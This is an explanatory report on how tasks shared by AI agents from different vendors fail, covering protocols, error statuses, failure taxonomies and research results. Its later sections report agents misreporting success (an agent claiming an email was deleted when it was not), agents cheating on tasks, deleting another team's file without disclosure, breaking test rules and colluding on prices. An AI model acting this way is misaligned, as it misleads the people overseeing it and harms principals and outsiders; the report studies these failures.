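# When AI agents from several vendors fail together: what counts as failure, and who answers for the whole task

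## How agents from different companies come to share one task

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to work through a task in repeated steps instead of giving a single answer. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process claims and negotiate with suppliers. Most agents work alone or with others in the same company. Since 2025, however, common technical standards have let one company's agent pass work to another's with no person in between. A task shared this way can fail even though every agent reports success, and nobody has yet settled who should notice the failure or who should answer for it.

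### Agents and the parties behind them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (such as a web search or a booking form), observes the result, and starts again. Ordinary software around the model runs the loop by turning the model's text into actions and feeding the results back as new text. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent, however good its model. It uses "plan" for output that would pass as planning if a person had produced it, and makes no claim about whether the model understands.

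In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on groups of agents, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) express a similar loop mathematically. At step t, the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds a memory mₜ. It draws the relevant context from both, cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ), and reasons from the observation and that context, rₜ = R(xₜ, cₜ). It then makes a plan for its goal, acts, and adds what happened to its memory. The memory term is the one that makes cooperation difficult, because two agents can receive the same message xₜ and respond differently if their memories differ. If the agents belong to different companies, neither can normally read the other's memory.

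Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant whose manager agent needs an ingredient urgently and asks several suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. The manager agent is the *coordinating agent* (engineers also say "orchestrator"), which splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents. A *handoff* is the point at which one agent passes work, data or authority to another. A *run* is everything all the agents do, from the restaurant's first request to the final outcome, and can include a good deal of work inside the suppliers' systems that the restaurant never sees.

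The people and companies behind each agent have different roles. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, which is the restaurant for one agent and the supplier for the other. The *vendor* is the company that builds and sells the agent or the model inside it. The *deployer* is whoever puts the agent to use under their own authority. A restaurant that rents its agent from a software company is both deployer and principal, and the software company is the vendor.

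When a company rents an agent that a vendor hosts, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent, because the company still has authority over what the agent does. Renting alone therefore does not add a second independent party to the run. The harder cases begin when a handoff involves another agent that is under someone else's authority.

### How the agents connect

Connecting two firms' agents used to mean writing new software for each pair of partners. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now looks after the main standards, says in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that engineers in supply chains and finance kept running into this problem. Common standards would also give companies more freedom to choose providers on cost or performance, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explained.

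The standard for connecting agents is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google released in April 2025. A company that wants its agent to take on outside work publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and what login it requires. Another agent, the client, fetches the card, sends a message and, for longer jobs, follows a numbered task until it ends in a state such as "completed". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, traces the design to the assumption that the other agent is opaque. The client gets the card, the task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

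The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects an agent to its tools and data. Each tool has a description of the input it takes and the output it returns. In the restaurant, the manager agent uses MCP to read its own inventory and A2A to deal with the supplier. The two relationships differ in who decides how the work gets done. An agent calls a tool for a defined operation, whereas a remote agent, as Jones and Blount describe it, "owns its execution". It may draw on private information, call its own tools, and come back with a question or a substitute ingredient. MCP is already very widely used. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project.

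Neither standard defines what the terms of an order mean. A2A has a general model of a task, and Jones and Blount concede that no such model could include every rule of commerce or finance. Extensions add the rules for a particular trade. For example, one structures a checkout, and another carries proof that somebody authorised the payment. If an agent's card marks an extension as required, both sides must understand it before they can interact. Where no extension covers a term, each agent interprets it from its own instructions and memory.

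The partners in a run may not be known when it starts. A deployer can choose them in advance by writing the details of particular agent cards into its own agent's settings. But the A2A project's documentation also describes a method in which the agent searches a registry (a catalogue of cards) for any agent with a given skill and receives a list of matches. There is no single worldwide registry, so the matches depend on which one the agent searches.

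The choice of agent then rests largely on how vendors describe their own agents. Ghumare writes that a routing agent reads the skills section of a card to decide where to send work, and that the examples there are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Vendors can sign their cards cryptographically so that a client can check that nobody has altered the file, but a signature is not evidence that the agent does the job well.

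Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in 2026, points out that if a coordinating agent selects its partners during a task, no human chose the combination of agents that did the work. Those partners may also bring in others, as when Company X's agent hands off to Company Y's, which calls Company Z's. Whoever deployed the first agent may not know which other agents worked on the task. This fits poorly with liability rules that assume one identifiable system under one human's authority.

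It is harder to establish how often this happens in practice. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A and lists production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. But the foundation has an interest in the protocol's success, and an organisation can back a standard without using it to exchange work. Reid and colleagues consulted people in marketplaces, insurance, finance and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 firms had plenty of agents but rarely set out to connect them into systems, except in coding tools that start helper agents to work in parallel. Their consultation was small (they thank ten people for it), and the market changes quickly. Probably both accounts are right, and agents from different companies do share tasks, but still mostly in a few places.

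### Three settings

A company's options when a run goes wrong depend on which rules bind the other agents in it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

The easiest case is one where a single organisation governs every agent. One example is the orchestrator agent from the software company ServiceNow, which coordinates specialised agents across a firm's departments. The agents may come from several vendors, but one organisation sets their objectives and permissions, controls the systems they run on, and can change any of these without asking anyone else. If two agents misinterpret each other's messages, that organisation has the authority to inspect both and repair the handoff.

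In the next setting, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. Reid and colleagues split the rules into an agreement (each party's obligations, how to resolve disputes) and a common infrastructure (message formats, a way to establish identity). They compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within one international framework. Each organisation still governs only its own agent and can inspect or correct the others only as far as the rules allow.

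Deployed examples of this second setting exist, but most are not quite joint work. On Amazon's marketplace, retailers' pricing agents compete rather than share a task, changing prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, under terms that Amazon sets. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, which is much closer to a joint purchase, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

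Mobile phones provide a better example of two companies' agents doing one job. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Tencent's messaging app WeChat is connecting over A2A to the assistants that Huawei and other manufacturers build into their phones. A user can ask the assistant to start a call or send a message, and the assistant passes the request to the app, with authorisation required twice. This task is shorter and simpler than a purchase that passes through several firms, but it shows the basic arrangement working between two large companies.

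The last setting has no common rules. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, let people create agents that check in to flights and navigate customer-service systems on the open web, with no list of acceptable counterparties set in advance. These agents may be unable to detect whether the other party is a person or an agent, or to identify whose agent it is. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

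They also describe the setting as something an organisation chooses when it decides where to deploy, though their own warnings suggest that the choice is not always deliberate. A firm may build a service agent for human customers and believe that it governs the whole system. If a customer then sends their own agent to handle the conversation, the firm is sharing a run with software it knows nothing about.

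### An order for parts

The following invented example belongs to the second setting, with shared rules. It illustrates a hazard that Reid and colleagues describe, in which two organisations' agents exchange a field labelled "deadline" but attach different meanings to it.

Company X needs parts for its production line. Its coordinating agent places an order on an online marketplace with the term "deadline: 14 March", meaning the parts must arrive by that day. Company Y's sales agent reads this as the dispatch date. The marketplace's rules require Y's agent to read the terms back before accepting an order, but it accepts without doing so. Company Z's agent takes over the shipment and books three-day freight. All three agents report "completed". The parts leave on 14 March and arrive on 17 March, and X's production line stops.

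Each of the three reports is defensible on its own. X's agent placed an order and obtained an acceptance. Y's agent sold the parts and met the date as it understood it, and Z's agent booked the freight. The run produced no error messages. Reid and colleagues call this kind of miscommunication a silent failure, since each agent acts on its own interpretation.

Forms with fixed fields, the usual engineering remedy, would not have helped much. Reid and colleagues recommend them because loose prose between agents causes many handoffs to go wrong. In their example, a booking agent receives a travel request with no departure airport, so it stops and asks. But X's order has no blank fields and its deadline is a valid date, so a program that checks the form will accept it. Reid and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that organisations also agree in advance on what terms such as "delivery"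 mean.

The read-back might have caught the mistake, depending on how Y's agent worded it. "We will dispatch on 14 March" would have shown X's agent the mismatch, but a word-for-word repeat of "deadline: 14 March" would not have.

The three companies are also in different positions afterwards. X's agent used an ambiguous word, Y's agent broke a marketplace rule, and Z's agent did the job it was given and had no reason to know about X's production line. The evidence is split among them. X knows what it meant by the deadline, Y has the record of how its agent interpreted the word, and Z has the freight booking.

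This order raises three questions. What should have counted as a sign that the whole order was failing, when every agent reported success? Who is responsible for getting the parts to X on time, as opposed to placing the order, selling the parts or booking the freight? And how could anyone have watched the whole order while it was under way, when three separate companies held its records?

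## What counts as a failure of the whole run

In the parts order, three agents reported "completed", but a production line stopped. To call that a failure, someone has to judge the whole run instead of each agent's report. A *composed failure* is a run that misses a stated standard because of how its agents' actions combine, whether or not any agent broke its own specification.

A standard counts as stated if somebody recorded it before the outcome was known, for example in an instruction, a contract or a law. Otherwise any disappointing result could be called a failure afterwards. Company X's instruction to its agent that the parts must arrive by 14 March meets this test, even though Company Y never saw it. The condition about combined actions excludes runs that one agent spoils alone. If Company Z's freight agent had crashed before booking anything, the parts would also have been late,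 but fixing that agent would have been enough to solve the problem.

A company can test its own agent thoroughly and still learn little about the runs that agent will join. Reid and colleagues argue that failures in a group of agents "do not decompose across individual agents", so whoever governs the group has to examine it as a system.

### An error that travels

Suppose Y's sales agent records the wrong part number. Z's agent ships the parts listed in the record, X's agent files the confirmation, and the wrong parts arrive. X's agent could have compared the record with the original order. Under the definition, this is a composed failure rather than Y's alone, because the outcome depended on the other two agents relying on the record as well as on the mistake in it.

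Current agents seem to be poor at catching each other's mistakes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for separate principals. Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials in an isolated container and could reach the others only by message. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They sometimes repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another's factual claim. One lead agent submitted its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without fetching any of the four itself. In other runs, an agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, the rest of the group accepted this, and none of them tried again.

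How the team is arranged affects how far such an error spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats the problem like an epidemic, in which an agent that accepts a false claim can pass it on. In its experiments, errors soon reached most of the team when agents were densely connected or worked through a central hub, but built up more slowly when communication was decentralised.

### Small errors that add up

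Suppose an order takes ten steps, all of them necessary, and each works 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four orders in ten fail.

The steps are all necessary because each agent does a different part of the job, so a correct freight booking can't make up for a wrong part number. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts this with a circuit that has redundant copies of the same component, where one copy can make up for another's error.

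Independence, however, is an assumption. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set out what remains without it. For m steps with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chance that all of them succeed obeys a classical pair of limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

With ten steps at 95%, the lower limit on the whole run's success rate is 9.5 − 9 = 50% and the upper limit is 95%. Out of a hundred orders, each step fails on five. Fifty orders fail if no two steps fail on the same order, but only five fail if all ten steps fail on the same ones. We can't tell from the reliability of the individual steps which case is closer to the truth. At 90% per step, the lower limit falls to zero.

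Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how far real agents are from failing independently, using 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran on the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time. Such agents each succeeded on about 61% of tasks. If they failed independently, both would succeed on 37% of tasks, but the measured overlap implies about 59%.

Shared weaknesses therefore help a chain of agents, because the failures fall on the same few runs. They do harm when one agent is supposed to check or back up another, because the second agent tends to fail where it is needed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap in failures, but choosing that model from another vendor brought no significant further reduction. If this holds more widely, the fact that two agents come from different vendors is weak evidence that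 their mistakes are independent.

This arithmetic applies across many runs. In any single failed order, a particular step went wrong, so the case counts as a composed failure only if the standard sets a rate. If X requires nine in ten orders to arrive on time and the contributor behind each step promises 95%, every contributor can keep that promise while X receives only six in ten orders on time.

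Errors can also add up within one run. If three agents' terms each allow a one-day delay, the parts can arrive three days late without any agent breaking its terms.

The main study of how errors multiply under different team structures is Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same across 260 combinations of model, team and task set. One of their measures, error amplification, uses the agents' execution traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused.

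| Structure | Error amplification in traces | Average task success | Task failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, outputs simply joined | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus some direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Coordinator that checks the others' work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

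The last column divides each structure's average failure rate by the single agent's, and the differences there are small. (Kim and colleagues' own figure for this ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3.) The figure of 17.2 cannot mean seventeen times as many failed tasks, because the single agent already failed more than half of them. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, error amplification was no longer a statistically significant predictor of success. The type of task mattered far more. Compared with one agent, a team with a coordinator did 81% better on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parallel parts, and 50% worse on the planning game, where each move depends on the one before.

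In the study, numerical errors did grow as agents passed them along. Answers were more than 5% off the correct value in 21–24% of cases with one agent, in 18% when a coordinator checked the agents' work, and in 26% when agents had a coordinator and could also contact each other directly.

A central coordinator limited errors in this study but spread them quickly in *From Spark to Fire*. This is probably because Kim and colleagues' coordinator cross-checked the other agents' reasoning before combining it, whereas a hub that only forwards messages can pass an error straight to every agent. X's coordinating agent is closer to a forwarding hub, since it can't see how Y's or Z's agent reached its result.

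### When every agent did its job

Y's agent broke one rule in the order for parts by skipping the read-back. But a word-for-word read-back would have met the marketplace's requirement without revealing the mistake. Every agent would then have followed the rules and its own company's instructions, and the parts would still have been late.

Safety engineers know from older technology that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on work showing this and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system.

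*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that approving each agent separately does not guarantee that the agents are safe together. If a forbidden result requires two abilities and two agents each have a different one, neither can reach the result alone, but the pair can. For example, one agent might be able to look up a customer's address and another the dates when that customer is on holiday. Each lookup is harmless alone, but a burglar could use the two together. An inspector who approves the agents one by one will miss this. The proof does not show that combinations of approved agents often fail.

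A sceptic could reply that the parts order was just badly specified, because "deadline" was ambiguous. If X had written "the parts must reach our factory by 14 March", they would have arrived in time, or Y's agent would have declined the order. On this view, the remedy is to write better orders, and the term "composed failure" overstates what was a careless mistake.

No party could have written the joint specification. X did not know how Y's agent would read the word, or that Z's freight would take three days. Y knew nothing about X's production line, and Z joined after the others had fixed the terms. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes the same problem in the protocols that connect agents. A researcher who finds a security flaw in one protocol can usually report it to whoever maintains that protocol. But if a flaw appears only when two protocols work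 together, there may be no one to report it to, because "no single party controls the full composed path".

The marketplace could define "deadline" for everyone, as the sceptic says. But the next order may fail over partial deliveries, time zones or substitute parts, and which of these matters depends on which agents take part. The missing clause is easy to write once a failure has revealed it. On the open web, where no platform sets terms, it isn't clear who would write it. In any case, the objection concerns the cause and the remedy. Whatever those are, X's production line stopped and the run missed X's standard.

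### Prices that suit every seller

The definition is hardest to apply when every participant is satisfied. Suppose five sellers on the marketplace use agents to price the same part, and all five agents settle well above the competitive price. The sellers never agreed to this, and their agents exchanged no messages. Each seller earns more because buyers pay more.

Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines it as algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude.

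A textbook model shows how such prices can last. N sellers of the same product share a profit of Π in each period. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all of Π once, but then the others cut their prices too and the profit disappears. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping the price high is worth Π/N per period, or Π/(N(1 − δ)) in total, and undercutting is worth Π. High prices therefore hold if δ is at least 1 − 1/N for every seller. That threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five, so collusion becomes harder as sellers join, and a single seller whose δ is below the threshold can end it.

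Experiments are broadly consistent with this. In simulated markets, simple programs that learn to set prices by trial and error end up charging collusive prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, agents built on language models did the same, possibly faster, and under many different wordings of their instructions. But the paper's own model and experiments indicate that collusion weakens when some agents are less patient than others.

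The evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places where only two competed. Profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A regulator who examined either station's software alone could have missed the effect.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found a different result in simulated markets where the buyers could collude. Some models colluded in almost every market when their instructions encouraged it, others consistently refused, and none colluded without encouragement. Both findings can be true because these scenarios differ enough from repeated price-setting by sellers. Collusion without instructions seems a real possibility in markets with a few similar sellers, but much less certain where many different agents compete.

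Sellers may be able to harm consumers without matching each other's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of consumers' shopping agents. Their strategies reinforce each other, and consumers lose out even without any agreement.

The definition only partly fits these cases. The harm plainly comes from how the agents' actions combine. Buyers or a competition authority have to set the standard, since the sellers got what they wanted. The word "run" fits less well, because rival sellers do not share a task. A buyer's request for quotes could be treated as the task, with all five sellers' agents answering it, but high prices develop over many such requests. This is more accurately called a failure of the market, and probably only a monitor with data from many sellers could detect it.

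### By whose standard

A run fails by somebody's standard. This was true of the other cases too, but the sellers' case makes it explicit. The parts order failed by X's standard but, at least until X complained, not by Y's or Z's. An order can also meet X's standard and fail the marketplace's. If X had allowed an extra week, the parts would have arrived in time, but the order would still have broken the read-back rule.

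In one scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents for a client and a vendor had to settle a dispute about a service outage. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage. A single score for the run would have recorded a success and hidden the vendor's loss.

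In the contract negotiations, the two sides missed gains jointly available to them in 73 of 175 valid agreements. Neither side may have noticed, because each had a signed contract that matched the other's.

For these reasons they recommend judging each agent against its own principal's instructions and the rules of the setting, such as an auction. This can't be the only test, though, because the five sellers' agents served their principals very well and would pass unless the marketplace's rules forbid what they did.

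Regulators' standards cover some harms to outsiders. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

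The parts order would almost certainly fall outside this. X lost production time, a financial loss that probably doesn't count as "harm to property". The list doesn't include high prices, so competition law would cover the case of the five sellers.

The case is harder if X makes ventilators, a hospital receives one late, and a patient dies. The harm is now serious enough, and the word "indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes. But the definition refers to "an AI system", in the singular, and here three systems contributed without any of them malfunctioning. Arguably, the broader word "incident" covers this.

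The duty to report is a bigger obstacle. The Act places it on the provider (roughly, the vendor) of a high-risk system. That category covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and is unlikely to include ordinary purchasing agents. Even if it did, the general 15-day deadline depends on a provider being able to link its own system to the harm, or at least find such a link reasonably likely. Each of the three vendors would see a third of the evidence and could honestly conclude that its agent had worked correctly. Treating the three agents as one large AI system doesn't help much either, because no company put that system on the market. The definition can be stretched to cover harm that several systems cause together, but the reporting duty was written for one system with one provider.

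### What studies of failed runs have counted

The best-known attempt to classify failures in groups of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They counted a run as failed if the system did not achieve its intended task, in effect applying only the user's standard.

Six experts first read about 150 traces from five systems and noted the kinds of failure they saw. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting list had 14 failure modes. OpenAI's o1 language model used the list to label all 1,642 traces in the full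 collection, which came from seven systems. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77.

The modes fall into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not recognising that the task is finished | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting differently from stated reasoning, assuming instead of asking, withholding information | 32.3% |
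| Checking the result | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early | 23.5% |

Y's agent would fall into the second category, under proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification, which made up 6.8% of the failures. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standards such as A2A will solve this kind of problem, because they saw it even when agents in one system wrote to each other in plain language. They suspect the agents are bad at working out what another agent needs to know.

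The first category partly supports the sceptic about specifications, since it includes vague instructions and badly defined roles. In one software-writing system, clearer roles raised task success by 9.4%, and an added check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%, with the same underlying model. But a single developer controlled that system and could rewrite any part of it, whereas no one developer controls all of X, Y and Z.

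The models were also old, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every system had a single developer. The shares are therefore a poor guide to how today's agents from different companies fail together.

Later work with the same taxonomy also casts doubt on whether the shares show how often each mode ruins a run. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied the taxonomy to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses computer outages, and compared successful runs with failed ones. Repeated steps, the most common mode in the original study, appeared in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. An engineer may well query the same measurement several times to see whether a repair is holding.

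The strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, in which the agent declared success without checking the facts. Sebin and colleagues also list this among the flaws that a run can survive, so it suggests failure but doesn't prove it. Failed runs had an average of 2.6 failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful of the three models, and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the least successful.

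*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studied agents that can consult a stronger model, also found incorrect verification to be one of the two leading errors. The other was ignoring another agent's input, which made up only 1.9% of failures in the original study. The difference makes sense because agents that can consult an advisor have more opportunities to ignore advice.

Other researchers have found MAST's list too short. *MAADBench* (2026) adds one category for weaknesses of a single agent and another for errors that spread from an earlier step. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a new list of 65 types of failure, drawn partly from problems that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found no counterpart in MAST for 63% of those reported failures, although MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

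Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to give the agents separate owners, which none of these follow-ups did. Instead of reusing MAST, they built a new list of 20 failure modes, several of which could hardly occur within one company. Agents disclosed their principals' private spending limits to the other side. They changed a principal's conditions, such as a price ceiling, when they passed work on. Some reported that a document was "not provided" when another agent held it and nobody had asked that agent for it. Whether an agent contacted the others depended mostly on whether its instructions mentioned that they held something it needed.

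Shekkizhar and colleagues relied largely on automated labelling and tested each model in the software that suits it best, so they claim only that these failures occur and give no general rates. Their clearest result is that a run's overall score depended mostly on the lead agent's finished document, and a lead that wrote a long, plausible document without contacting anybody could still score well.

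## The signals agents and systems give, and what each one misses

A *failure signal* is an observable event or measurement that someone takes as evidence that a run has failed or is failing. The most familiar kind is an error message. The parts order was a silent failure, so it produced no error message, but it did leave other evidence. Y's agent skipped a read-back, and Z's freight booking implied an arrival three days after X's deadline. How useful such evidence is depends on who has it and how often it also appears in orders that go well.

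| Signal | Who emits it | Who can see it | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error code or task state | The tool or agent doing the work | The caller, and others only if the caller passes it on | Wrong work that finishes without an error | Errors the agent recovers from |
| The agent's own report | The agent | Its principal and the agent that gave it the work | Mistakes the agent has not noticed or leaves out | Obstacles that do not exist |
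| Check of the final result | The buyer, or a test program | Whoever runs the check | Shortcuts, harm to others, anything the check leaves out | Good results in an unexpected form |
| Broken rule or skipped step | A platform or monitor that knows the rule | Whoever holds the record of that step | Runs that keep every rule and still fail | Skipped steps that make no difference |
| Human override | A person who stops or corrects the agent | That person's organisation | Whatever nobody is watching | Changes of mind and misunderstandings |
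| Near miss | A monitor with a limit to measure against | Whoever holds both the limit and the measurement | Sudden failures, and anything without a limit | Tight runs that succeed |
| Loop or cost overrun | The software that runs the agent | The deployer, who pays for it | Quick, cheap mistakes | Hard tasks that need many steps |
| Outside complaint | A customer or anyone else affected | Whoever receives it | Harm that nobody notices or connects to the run | Mistaken or manipulative complaints |

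### What "failed" and "error" mean in three standards

An order like X's can produce status messages under three specifications. A2A covers the handoffs between agents, and MCP covers an agent's calls to its tools. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, covers the records that engineers read afterwards. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation such as a tool call. A run's spans together make up a *trace*, the time-ordered record of what agents received, did and returned.

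In A2A, the agent doing the work reports the task's state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0, lists nine states. "Completed" means the task "has finished successfully", and "failed" means it "has finished with an error". A task can also end as "canceled", or as "rejected" if the agent decides not to do it. Most of the other states mean the agent is still working or needs something, such as more information or a login. The definitions don't specify whose idea of success applies, so Y's agent can correctly mark the order "completed" once the parts leave on 14 March.

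The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reports on single tool calls. MCP's *Tools* (2026) reserves *protocol errors* for server faults and faults in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. A *tool execution error* means that the tool received the request but could not carry it out, perhaps because an outside service failed or a date was out of range. This error comes inside an ordinary result, with "isError" set to true. The result is still labeled "complete", which means only that the exchange is over.

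This design lets the model fix its own mistakes. If a booking tool replies that the departure date must be in the future, the model can try a later date. Protocol errors are less useful to a model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, describes them as errors the model never sees, although the specification allows the software around the model to pass them to it.

The boundary between protocol errors and tool execution errors has also moved. An invalid argument, such as a past date, used to count as a protocol error. Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* proposed the present rule, which counts it as a tool execution error. A company that tracks protocol errors could therefore see the number fall even if its agents behave as before.

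OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* defines three statuses, one of which applies to each span. "Error" means the operation contains an error. "Ok" means a developer or operator has validated the operation as successful. "Unset" is the default and stays in place when an operation ends without an error, so a normal success has the same status as an operation that nobody has examined.

What counts as an error also depends on context. Under OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors*, a "not found" reply is an error if the file was supposed to exist, but not if the program was only checking whether it did. If the software retries after an error and succeeds, the span for the whole operation should not show the error.

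The same event can therefore look quite different in the three systems:

| What happens | A2A task state | MCP tool result | OpenTelemetry status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work finishes without trouble | Completed | isError: false | Unset, or Ok if a developer or operator has validated it |
| A tool refuses a past date, and the agent corrects it and finishes | Completed | isError: true, then false | Error on the refused call, Unset on the whole operation |
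| The other agent declines the job | Rejected | No direct equivalent | No equivalent |
| The agent needs more information | Input required | Input required | No equivalent |
| The agent sends the wrong parts without noticing | Completed | isError: false | Unset |

Translating A2A's "completed" into OpenTelemetry's "Ok" would be a mistake on a dashboard that combines all three. The working agent sets "completed" itself, whereas "Ok" is supposed to reflect a developer's or operator's judgement. "Ok" also overrides "Error", and OpenTelemetry advises analysis tools to suppress the errors they would otherwise raise on a span with that status. The translation could therefore silence alerts on runs where an agent wrongly reports success.

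OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP provide the label "tool_error" for a result marked isError, but software does not always apply it. The GitHub user strawgate pointed out that FastMCP, a framework for building MCP tools, did not set the label anywhere. jboolean (2025) submitted a fix for a similar gap in a library from the monitoring company Datadog. The library had left some failed tool calls unmarked in traces, so anyone who searched those traces for errors would have missed them.

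The three standards also differ in how much work they describe. An A2A state covers one task between two agents, and MCP has no session that ties one tool call to the next. None of the three has a status for X's whole order.

### When an agent reports that it is done

An agent's own report is the easiest signal to collect, and other companies often have no other signal. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how far such reports can be trusted. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and chat access. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

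In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under repeated pressure, and after asking for confirmation, it wiped the email setup on its own machine, reported "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, which the local reset had not touched, and had to reinstall Ash's email.

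Checking the result might not have helped here. The email was gone from Ash's machine, so a test that searched only there would have confirmed the report.

Ash's reports went wrong in a similar way when another researcher demanded that Ash erase his name from its records. Ash removed the name from its memory files and told him that "the record is gone", but the name was still in their current conversation. Shapira and colleagues note that each of Ash's statements was defensible on its own, much like the three reports of "completed" in the parts order.

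Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, measures a related problem, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The test runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

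Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so even the vendor's name is a poor guide to how often an agent cheats. A company in X's position probably has more reason to trust "completed" from an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra than from one running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it may not know which model an agent uses, because A2A does not require the agent to reveal it.

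In one of the test's examples, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The task succeeded by the standard of whoever wanted the space, even though it harmed the other team.

Asking an agent about its conduct afterwards is not a reliable remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether five models would break the rules of its cybersecurity exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five did, and that when the testers asked about it later, the models described the rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time.

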